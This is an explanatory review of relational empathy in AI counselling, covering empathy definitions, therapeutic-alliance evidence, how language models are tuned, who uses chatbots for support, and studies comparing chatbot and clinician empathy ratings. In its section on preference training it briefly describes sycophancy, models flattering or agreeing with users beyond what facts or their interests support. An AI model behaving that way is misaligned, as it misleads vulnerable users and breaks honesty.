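# Relational empathy in AI counselling: how language models fail to attune to clients, and the risks for vulnerable people

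## Relational empathy in counselling and the use of language models for support

Relational empathy is empathy that two people build together. A counsellor works out what a client is going through, says so, checks with the client whether that is right, and adjusts. Psychotherapists have written about it since the 1950s. It has recently become relevant to software because many people in distress now describe their troubles to language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The replies are usually warm, but warmth is only a small part of what a counsellor does, and a warm reply can fail to reflect what the person is going through.

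In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot late at night. She says that her father's funeral was on Tuesday and that she wishes everyone would stop telling her how well she is coping. The chatbot offers condolences, says that grief is different for everyone, calls her strength remarkable, and ends with five suggestions, including a journal, a regular bedtime and a bereavement group.

The reply was not unkind, and most of it was true, but it praised the woman for coping, which was the very thing she had complained about. It also assumed she was sad, though she had shown only irritation. A counsellor might have said, "All this praise seems to leave you no room for not coping. Is that close?" She could then say no, she is troubled because she felt relieved when he died, and people are admiring her for it. The counsellor's guess would have been wrong, but the reply would still have been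 better because she could easily correct it.

### Cognitive, affective and expressed empathy

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) describes empathy as understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express. Research on counselling needs narrower terms, because a person can have one kind of empathy without the others. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to that person's feeling. Expressed empathy is wording that conveys understanding or concern, whether or not the speaker understands or feels anything, so a tired doctor can express plenty of empathy while feeling none.

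Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, add motivational empathy, meaning concern for someone's welfare and a readiness to act on it. They expected AI systems to recognise emotions well, but argued that current systems neither share feelings nor care about anyone. Their argument is conceptual and no experiment supports it, although researchers can test their prediction about recognition.

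Expressed empathy is the easiest kind for researchers to score because it shows in a transcript. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, looked for four components in what therapists said: emotional reactions (warmth, compassion, concern), interpretations (stating what the client seems to feel), explorations (questions to find out more) and reflections (restating what the client said, with or without a guess at the deeper meaning). By this scheme, the reply to the bereaved woman contains a lot of emotional reaction, one mistaken interpretation and no exploration.

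### Relational empathy, from Rogers to the CARE measure

Much of the later work on empathy starts from a 1959 definition by Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy. He wrote that to be empathic is to perceive "the internal frame of reference of another with accuracy", as if one were that person, without ever losing the "as if". A counsellor who loses it is identifying with the client rather than empathising.

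Rogers defined empathy as something that happens within the counsellor. Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, a psychologist who developed Rogers's ideas, described it as a process involving both people in *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981). The cycle begins when one person attends closely while another expresses something of their experience. In the first phase, the listener takes in the speaker's feeling and meaning until they become vivid to the listener too. In the second, the listener tries to convey this understanding. In the third, the speaker perceives the understanding or fails to. The speaker's next words usually give the listener some feedback about whether they felt understood, which the listener can use as the cycle repeats.

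Empathy can fail between any two phases. The listener may understand but say nothing, or express that understanding badly. The client may misread an accurate reply, or notice a mistake and keep quiet about it. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, called this slippage and cited measurements consistent with it. Outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated only weakly with the clients' own ratings, and sometimes not at all. Therapists' ratings of themselves also matched their clients' ratings poorly. How empathic a conversation seems therefore depends on whom one asks, and Barrett-Lennard expected the client's view to be most directly related to whether therapy helps.

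Barrett-Lennard also required the listener to have an inner response to the client, which a language model may be unable to have. A listener who mirrors a client's words in a concerned manner without that response is not empathising in his sense, however apt the words. If a model has no inner response, none of its replies are empathic in this sense. The client's experience is a separate part of his cycle, so a person may still feel understood by such a reply, and that feeling may do some good.

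Medicine has a definition of empathy that depends less on the clinician's inner life. In *Empathy and quality of care*, Mercer and Reynolds (2002) say that clinical empathy has emotional and moral components, but they describe it in practice as the ability to understand the patient's situation, perspective and feelings; to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy; and to act on it with the patient in a helpful way. This definition underlies the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, a questionnaire from Scottish primary care in which patients rate the clinician. The definition suits the study of chatbots fairly well because most of it concerns conduct. The reply to the bereaved woman, for example, went straight to action with little sign of understanding and no attempt to check it.

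The checking that Mercer and Reynolds describe and the feedback that Barrett-Lennard describes both point to attunement, which means continuously adjusting what one says, and when, to the client's changing state. Attunement is relational empathy over time, so a single reply can show only part of it.

### The therapeutic alliance and its link with outcome

Empathy belongs to a wider working relationship, the therapeutic alliance. In the standard account, by the psychologist Edward Bordin, client and counsellor agree on the goals of the work and the tasks that make it up, and have a bond. Questionnaires measure the alliance with statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on." A strain or breakdown in the alliance is called a rupture, and the work of restoring it is called repair. A single remark can be empathic, but the alliance develops across the whole exchange and cannot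 be identified with any one remark, as Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled results from 53 studies, found a significant positive relation between the alliance and perceptions of the therapist's empathy.

Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies from 1978 to 2017, with more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2% of the results showed a negative correlation.

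A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two quantities have no straight-line relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common, here about 8%. If alliance and outcome both follow bell curves and clients are split at the midpoint of each, about 59 of every 100 clients with a better-than-average alliance would have a better-than-average outcome, against about 41 of every 100 with a worse-than-average alliance. That difference is modest, and other factors account for most of how a client fares. Psychotherapy researchers take the correlation seriously because it recurs across types of therapy, ways of measuring and countries.

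It is harder to tell whether a good alliance makes people better. Clients who are already improving may come to think well of their therapists, or an ability to trust people may help both the relationship and the recovery. The correlations between alliance and outcome are consistent with either explanation. When researchers measure the alliance in the first five sessions, the correlation is 0.22, or about 5% of the variation in outcome, and *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) gives the same share. The correlation rises to 0.30 when they measure the alliance near the end of treatment, when clients know how things have gone. Flückiger and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the rise, that measurements taken close together in time usually correlate more strongly.

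Researchers cannot randomly assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist, so they cannot settle by experiment whether the alliance helps patients improve. Indirect evidence suggests that it plays some causal role. In 66 of the studies, researchers calculated the correlation between alliance and outcome with and without adjusting for other factors, such as patients' condition at intake and their early improvement. The adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other studies followed patients session by session and found that a change in a patient's alliance predicted a later change in that patient's symptoms. The alliance is therefore probably more than a by-product of early recovery, though these adjustments cannot account for factors that nobody measured.

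The figures for empathy are similar. Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome in their 2018 meta-analysis of 82 samples and 6,138 clients, and the same doubts about cause apply. Ratings of the therapist's empathy by clients, observers or the therapists themselves predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist had understood the client.

Empathic phrasing alone predicts almost nothing about how clients do. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients to test whether therapists who more often reflected clients' meaning back got better results, within the session or at the end of treatment. The average correlation was about 0.02. None of the underlying studies had rated the quality of the reflections, and much of the research covered only motivational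 interviewing for substance misuse. Even so, the gap between this correlation and the 0.28 for empathy itself is a strong reason to doubt that empathic wording alone will do for clients what empathy seems to do.

Elliott and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that timing, delivery and adjustment matter. They base this on close studies of transcripts, in which successful empathy has three parts: the client describes a trouble, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding. In one transcript, a therapist makes an over-ambitious guess about why a client, Paula, feels like a failure. After a silence, a heavy sigh and almost nine more seconds of silence, Paula says no. The therapist had several chances to notice the mistake before Paula answered. Such transcripts are evidence of how empathy succeeds and fails, but no one has yet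 quantified that evidence.

Chen and colleagues found slightly more favourable results for expressed empathy when they looked at single turns. In 1,573 recorded sessions, clients disclosed a little more about themselves right after a therapist's turn that scored higher on empathy or exploration. Rapport in the previous session was not linked to disclosure in this way. However, the sessions came from only 37 clients, and greater disclosure does not show that clients got better.

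All of this evidence comes from human therapists. The nearest exception is Flückiger and colleagues' analysis of 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, practically the same as face to face, so a working relationship evidently does not require meeting in person. But most of those 1,178 clients were following structured courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, in studies that predate ChatGPT. Rubin and colleagues cite a finding that, in one such course with a therapist available, the client's relationship with the program predicted symptom relief, while the relationship with the therapist predicted whether the client stayed. People may therefore be able to form something like an alliance with software, though its effects may differ from those of an alliance with a therapist.

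### How a language model comes to act as a counsellor

A language model learns mainly by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text from everything before it. The training text includes novels, self-help books, counselling manuals and forum threads where strangers comfort each other, so a model that predicts it well can also reproduce the way sympathetic people answer someone in trouble. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models generate working text before the reply, and this may contain a guess about the user's state of mind, although the basic design does not require one.

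*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of dialogue systems for mental health published between 2020 and May 2024. Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly built networks specifically for this purpose, often with explicit components for empathy, such as one that mimics the speaker's emotion. Later studies increasingly adapted general-purpose models. The newer systems converse far more flexibly and handle a wider range of problems, but they are harder to predict and control.

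A model trained only to predict text can continue a message but won't necessarily answer it helpfully, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the first model until its replies score well. The model therefore learns to reply in the style raters prefer. A rater who reads a stranger's message about a funeral may well prefer condolences, reassurance and five suggestions to a short question, which can look inadequate in writing. Quartz made a similar point in July 2026, writing that a model tuned to keep users happy produces longer and more flattering answers, which earn high marks for warmth. At the extreme this becomes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts or the user's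 interests support. Developers also train against sycophancy, with results that vary between models.

The next influence is the system prompt, written instructions that a company places before the conversation and that users do not normally see. It can give the model a name and a gentle tone, forbid diagnoses, or require a helpline number whenever suicide is mentioned. The same model can be a homework tutor or a supportive listener, depending on its system prompt. Findings about "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" as a counsellor therefore depend partly on the system prompt in use at the time of the study.

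Last, the model has only a limited record of the client. It receives the text of the current conversation, up to a maximum length, and in some products a few saved notes from earlier ones. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software drops or condenses the oldest part. In a typed exchange, Paula's sigh would be missing, and her nine seconds of silence would look like any other gap between messages, if the software passed on the timing at all. Users notice some of these limits. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) mentions an interview study of 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. They described it as an "emotional sanctuary", but its poor memory and safety restrictions sometimes left them feeling rejected.

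People use two kinds of language-model product for support. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an assistant that was not built as a treatment. A therapy chatbot is designed and presented as mental health support; one example is Therabot, from researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States. The underlying model can be much the same, but a therapy chatbot may add training on counselling dialogues, a stricter system prompt, crisis detection and sometimes a human who monitors the conversations. Good results from a therapy chatbot in a supervised trial are therefore weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot used without supervision, and problems found in general-purpose chatbots do not necessarily apply to therapy chatbots.

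### Who uses chatbots for emotional support

Nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, and the share is almost half among those in severe psychological distress, according to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint with matching figures, covers 584 adult users, of whom 29.3% used these tools for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of this use. At the same level of distress, people who tend to keep others at a distance were less likely to seek support from a chatbot.

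Dolan describes a University of Oxford survey of teenagers that found a far smaller number. Of 24,132 students at English secondary schools and colleges, 662 (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the English figure is a share of all students, whether or not they used AI. The students answered between February and May 2025, so the figure may well understate use today. Nearly 8,000 others stopped before reaching the question. Definitions also vary, and published estimates of how many AI users seek emotional support from it range from 3% to 70%, according to a review that Dolan cites.

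In the English data, 92.1% of the teenagers who used chatbots had also received other support in the past year, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care. This suggests that most of them used chatbots to supplement human help. However, roughly 50 students in the sample had only a chatbot, and 63.2% of the chatbot users still wanted more support than they had. Of those who rated the chatbot, 55.9% found it helpful and 12.8% found it unhelpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a trial would be needed to show whether anyone's condition improved.

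Other data also link distress with AI use, though the direction of the link is unclear. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI tools about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety, and 46% higher odds for depression, than those who did not. The questions covered all kinds of health concerns, and the researchers do not claim that AI use caused either condition. Worried people may ask more questions. The direction hardly matters for the design of these systems, because a disproportionate number of the people asking are unwell either way.

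People who turn to chatbots for support do so mostly for practical reasons. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists a shortage of providers, loneliness, an insurance system that leaves many Americans without affordable care, and the low cost and easy access of chatbots. Few people seem to choose a chatbot because they expect it to understand them better than a therapist would. In *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025), both a university sample of 1,155 and a national sample of 651 adults rated human therapists higher on emotional support and on fitting treatment to the person, and rated AI as more affordable. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health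 support.

### The steps of attunement

The definitions of empathy from Rogers to Mercer and Reynolds, and the transcript studies, describe it as something a counsellor does repeatedly throughout a conversation. It has four steps, and a language model can do one well and another badly.

The counsellor first forms a view of what the client feels and why, and revises it as the conversation continues. With the bereaved woman, this means noticing the irritation in her message rather than assuming sadness. When unsure, the counsellor asks before advising. The woman's message did not make clear what the praise meant to her, so no one could give her suitable advice before finding that out.

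The counsellor then responds in proportion to what the client has said. Much of this response is validation, which means telling a client that a feeling or reaction is understandable without necessarily agreeing that a belief is true. If the woman admits to relief at her father's death, a counsellor can tell her that many people feel this after a long illness, without agreeing that she must be a bad daughter. Proportion also applies to length and intensity, since too much sympathy can be as poorly attuned to a client as a cold reply.

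The fourth step is repair. Suppose the woman reads the five suggestions and types "ok thanks". A counsellor would notice her withdrawing, say that the advice seems to have missed the point, and ask what she had hoped to hear.

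## Ratings of single replies, where language models often beat professionals

In most studies of empathy in language models, researchers take one message from someone with a problem and one written reply, and ask readers how empathic the reply is. These single-reply ratings usually come from someone other than the person being helped. Models do very well on this measure, and their scores are the strongest evidence against the view that software cannot be empathic.

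### Comparisons with physicians, therapists and crisis volunteers

In the best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer medical questions. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with the physician's and the chatbot's answers, unlabelled and in random order. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale for "empathy or bedside manner", the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. The raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

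One person had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that it had probably reached the intestines and that many people swallow toothpicks, and even razor blades, without trouble. ChatGPT called the worry natural, gave similar reassurance at greater length, and told the person to try not to worry. Its reply scored 4.33 for empathy, compared with 2.00 for the physician's.

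The five raters were also coauthors, which could have biased them even though they did not know who had written each answer. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, therefore took 65 of the same questions to outsiders. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one answer while imagining that they had asked the question. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. The gap was less than half of what the clinicians had reported, but it was still 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), conventionally a medium effect. The chatbot's answers scored higher regardless of what the experiment led readers to believe about the author.

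Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, ran a test that was closer to counselling and gave the professionals a better chance. They wrote 18 short scenarios from couple therapy and recruited 13 professionals, mostly psychologists. Nine of the 13 had a background in work with couples. The professionals knew they were competing with ChatGPT. They had a month to write and no word limit, and their colleagues voted on which reply to enter for each scenario. ChatGPT, by then running GPT-4, received a long prompt about what makes therapy work, including a warning that empathy for one partner can hurt the other. The research team also picked the best of ChatGPT's replies.

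For each scenario, 830 American adults saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, without being told who wrote it. They rated it on five seven-point questions, including whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12. Readers could barely tell the two apart, identifying the therapists' replies correctly 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

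Hatch and colleagues report that therapists' replies were rated 1.63 standard deviations lower than the language model's. That would be a very large difference, but in the questionnaire's own units it is only about a third of a point per question. The effect size probably looks so large because the spread given with the two averages is under one point, while the paper's predicted ratings vary by about three points.

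Volunteers on a Toronto crisis line did no better. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked five of them to reply to ten short accounts of good and bad personal experiences. Then 247 readers compared those replies with GPT-4's, and about half of the readers did not know which was which. Overall, the readers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate and preferred them. Three further experiments gave the same result, including two with untrained writers whom the researchers had selected for their compassionate replies. But the crisis volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written test did not show them at their best.

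### How far the result generalises

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and healthcare professionals. Chatbots were rated more empathic in 13 of the 15. When the researchers pooled the 13 studies that had usable data, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). At that difference, a chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than a professional's in about 73% of comparisons. Howcroft and colleagues contrasted this with a 2019 review for the UK government, which had listed empathy and compassion among the human skills that AI cannot replicate.

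The results behind this average vary greatly between studies, and chance can explain almost none of the variation. Dermatologists scored higher than the chatbot in two studies. Professionals answered their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies. GPT-4 scored higher in one of these, and dermatologists scored higher than GPT-3.5 in the other. Only one study concerned requests for mental health support. GPT-4 scored 0.97 standard deviations higher than licensed professionals in that study, but the raters were a psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist.

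Another weakness is that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question. The remaining study used the validated ten-question CARE measure. In that study, ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead in the pooled analysis. The study covered only four patient emails, too few to establish that validated questionnaires shrink the gap, but the result is a reason to want more studies that use them.

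Ratings by patients are mixed. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which 64 patients, who didn't know who had written each answer, rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated answers to educational questions from people with cancer. The median empathy score was 4 out of 5 for both the chatbot and the physicians, although the physicians' scores tended to be slightly higher.

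### How a scoring scheme works

Most of these studies measured a general impression. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) worked with clinical psychologists to devise a scheme that rates three parts of empathy separately in written peer support: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. Each scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. Chen and colleagues looked for these three components, among others, in therapists' speech. The examples below come from Sharma, Miner and colleagues' paper and respond to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

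| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Hints at a feeling: "Everything will be fine" | Names the feeling: "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Mentions understanding: "I understand how you feel" | Specifies what the person feels: "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks a general question: "What happened?" | Asks about a particular feeling: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

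A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

The bereaved woman had complained of being told how well she was coping. Suppose someone replies, "I feel so sad for you. You must miss him terribly. Are you feeling lonely tonight?" The first sentence names the writer's feeling and scores 2 for emotional reaction. The second specifies a feeling the writer has inferred and scores 2 for interpretation. The third is a question about a particular feeling and scores 2 for exploration. The reply gets full marks, although it ignores her complaint and guesses wrongly about her grief. The counsellor replied, "All this praise seems to leave you no room for not coping. Is that close?" That would score 0 for emotional reaction, 2 for interpretation and perhaps 1 for exploration.

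The scheme measures how explicit and specific a reply is. Annotators also read the original message and may mark down an obvious misreading, but the level definitions do not require an interpretation to be correct. Software that applies the scheme may be worse than people at catching misreadings. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that scoring models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote, and a model that does so cannot assess whether a reply fits that message.

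Sharma and colleagues' data also show how low the human standard can be. Trained annotators scored 10,143 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and found no exploration in about three-quarters of the replies. A chatbot can therefore outscore ordinary peer supporters on exploration without asking good questions.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model do the scoring. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested when this works. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and three models of the time scored 200 text conversations by answering 21 questions from four schemes, including the one by Sharma and colleagues. The researchers measured agreement with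 weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other (median kappa 0.60 and 0.58), and much more closely than the untrained crowdworkers did (0.33). The crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts thought a supporter had been dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

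Gemini agreed most with the experts when the text contained an obvious cue. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, a judgement that mostly depends on spotting questions. It was only 0.17 for whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, although pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51. This is a serious weakness in a judge of counselling, because a model that recognises kind phrases but misses dismissal will give high marks to replies that hurt people.

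Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, used such a judge to compare models with a therapist. Mind Companion is an animated counsellor they designed for use under clinical supervision. It draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy that teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts and act on their values. The researchers had GPT-5.2 pick out emotionally charged moments from transcripts of 45 real sessions with 15 clients. They dropped those where the therapist had said almost nothing, which left 320. Three models then wrote replies at each moment, and a fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored their replies and the therapist's from 1 to 7.

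The judge rated every model above the human therapists. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.53 overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.47 and the small GPT-4.1-mini 6.23, while the therapists averaged 4.67. Eleven human experts, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, also rated GPT-5.2's replies above the therapists', by 5.30 to 3.52, without knowing which were which.

Compared with the experts, the judge nevertheless overrated both GPT-5.2 and the therapists, but especially GPT-5.2. On the pairs that the experts had seen, it scored GPT-5.2 at 6.65 and the therapists at 4.47. On avoiding counterproductive or inappropriate content, it gave GPT-5.2 a perfect 7 every time, while the experts' average was 5.10. The experts evidently saw faults that the judge missed, which fits the trouble Kumar and colleagues' model had with dismissive replies.

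Both the judge and the experts may have rewarded completeness. In person, a therapist can say a few words and convey the rest through tone, a nod or a pause, which a transcript leaves out. Kamber and colleagues think that their study's method probably explains the models' lead, and that the models' longer, more structured replies may lack attunement. The transcripts came from a treatment study with good results, yet the experts judged only 38% of the therapists' replies consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, against 90% of GPT-5.2's. Kamber and colleagues suggest that the therapists may have borrowed from other methods.

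### Length, time pressure and the choice of raters

Quartz attributes ChatGPT's win over the physicians to the length of its answers, which averaged 211 words against the physicians' 52. Length also mattered in other studies. In Muthukumar's *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people rated replies from ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals, and the longer replies usually seemed more compassionate. In one study of plastic surgery questions in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT's full answers beat the professionals', but its brief answers did not reliably do so.

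Statistical adjustment has not shown how much of the chatbots' lead comes from length. Ayers and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, and raters still preferred the chatbot 62.0% of the time. But those physicians' answers could be as short as about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's ran to 168 words or more, so the chatbot's answers were probably still much longer. Hatch and colleagues used software to score empathy in their 36 replies. ChatGPT's lead fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations after they adjusted for length and types of word. With so few replies, the adjusted figure is consistent with either no lead or a large one.

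A better method is to have everyone write about the same amount. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a research assistant trained in psychology and three models each wrote 100 to 150 words in reply to posts about work, parenting and relationships. The raters, who weren't told who wrote each reply, still found the models' replies more empathic. However, the study had only one human writer, who was told to help the person feel better, while the models were explicitly told to be empathic. Mind Companion offers some support for the finding, because its judge preferred GPT-4.1-mini to the therapists by a wide margin even though their replies were similar in length, averaging 33 and 30 words. Length therefore probably accounts for only part of the models' lead.

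Quartz also points out that the doctors on Reddit had patients to see. That may explain much of the gap in the 2023 study, and Ruben and colleagues warn that anonymous answers to strangers do not represent how physicians treat their own patients. A busy schedule cannot explain the later results, because the couple therapists had a month and knew they were competing. They lost narrowly, which suggests that professionals who have time and a reason to write warmly can come close to a model.

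The choice of raters is a more serious problem. Every rater in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies was an observer, and in research on human therapy, observers' ratings of empathy match clients' ratings poorly. Kumar and colleagues also found poor agreement in one set of written exchanges where the people seeking support had rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers matched those ratings better than experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the seekers and the crowdworkers were being polite. If so, the seekers' ratings are also an imperfect guide to whether a reply helped.

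The models' advantage also extends to people who receive the replies themselves. Ruben and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received a chatbot's reply felt more heard than people who received a human's, as long as they did not know who had written it. Raters also seem to be responding to the text itself. Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants, who did not know that any of the answers came from a chatbot, look for 13 features in the answers to the medical questions. The chatbot's answers contained more validation, more signs of listening and more collaborative language, and they seemed far less hurried. Answers with more validation, reassurance and listening got higher empathy ratings, whether a chatbot or a physician had written them. Together, the coded features explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' answers but only 22% for the chatbot's,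 so much of what readers liked or disliked in the chatbot's writing remains unidentified.

### Why a single reply leaves out attunement

A high rating is good evidence that a model can produce expressed empathy, and professionals themselves often prefer its replies. Such replies may comfort the people who receive them. The rating is much weaker evidence of relational empathy, because the rater judges the reply before the client has responded, and nobody finds out whether the model would notice a mistake and adjust.

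The study designs make this hard to avoid. When Ruben and colleagues selected their 65 questions, they left out exchanges in which an answer asked for more information, because that implied the conversation had continued. Only 12 of the original 195 exchanges were of this kind, but counsellors often should ask for more information. In Mind Companion's evaluation, the models received the earlier conversation, but the human therapist had conducted it. No model had to continue from its own previous replies or deal with a client it had misunderstood.

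## Reading a client's emotional state over a conversation

To follow a client's emotional state over a conversation, a model has to infer what the person feels, notice when the feeling changes, and judge what kind of reply the person wants. Ratings of single replies do not show whether it can do this as the person keeps talking. Suppose the bereaved woman admits, a few messages in, that she felt relieved when her father died. Her irritation has turned into something closer to guilt. A listener may notice this and still not know whether she wants to discuss the relief or only wanted to mention it.

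### What a written message leaves out

A counsellor in the same room could also hear the woman's voice and watch her face. In writing, "ok thanks" looks the same whether she is grateful or has given up on the conversation. Researchers have begun to build tests of how voice models handle such cues. *EmoS* (2026) includes dialogues where the speaker's feelings change in the last remark, such as from tension to elation after good news, and the change is mainly audible in the voice. *SpeechEQ* (2026) covers similar vocal cues over several turns. A model that received only the transcript could miss them.

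Access to images may not help much either. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested three models on images of eyes, each expressing one of six emotions. GPT-4o recognised all the sad and surprised eyes but only half of the frightened ones, while master's students recognised about two-thirds of the eyes for each emotion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%. All three models are now old.

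### Tests of emotion recognition and affective empathy

Models do better with written scenarios. Williams and Rosman also used the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, in which people work out what someone in a described situation would feel. GPT-4o scored 80% and psychology students scored 71%. On a test about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, three models got full marks, but the human comparison groups were children. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* describes a study in which models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new tests, which more than 400 people took. According to the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, the new tests were as reliable and clear as the originals.

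This is good evidence of a narrow form of cognitive empathy. Each scenario contains the facts needed to identify the emotion, and the correct answer is what a typical person would feel. A client, however, leaves facts out and may feel something unusual, such as relief at a death.

Affective empathy is much harder to test. Williams and Rosman gave the models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report their own emotional responses to others. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology undergraduates averaged between 44 and 45. Williams and Rosman concluded that models have far less affective empathy than people. But a model's answers about its own feelings depend on how its developer trained it to describe itself, so the score measures only whether the model claims to share people's feelings.

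Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, reached a similar conclusion from expert ratings. They took 500 counselling conversations, each reduced to a user's message and a therapist-style answer, and had nine models each reply once to every message. Two coauthors with psychiatric training scored the 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one. Safety averaged 4.89 and empathy 4.03. The models were also less reliably empathetic than safe. The raters gave 3 or less for empathy to 14.4% of GPT-4o's replies and 45.6% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, although more than 99% of each model's replies scored at least 4 for safety.

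Badawi and colleagues call this a "cognitive-affective gap", meaning that models give safe, well-organised advice that isn't attuned to the person's emotions. Their own averages fit this label poorly, because the qualities they class as cognitive (guidance, informativeness and safety) average 4.27, while those they class as affective (empathy, helpfulness and interpretation) average 4.31. Guidance scored lowest, at 3.80. The ratings do support the claim that these models were reliably safe and much less reliably empathic. Most of the models date from 2024 and several are small. Each gave one reply per message, so none had to follow a change in the person's feelings.

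### AttuneBench and its participants' own labels

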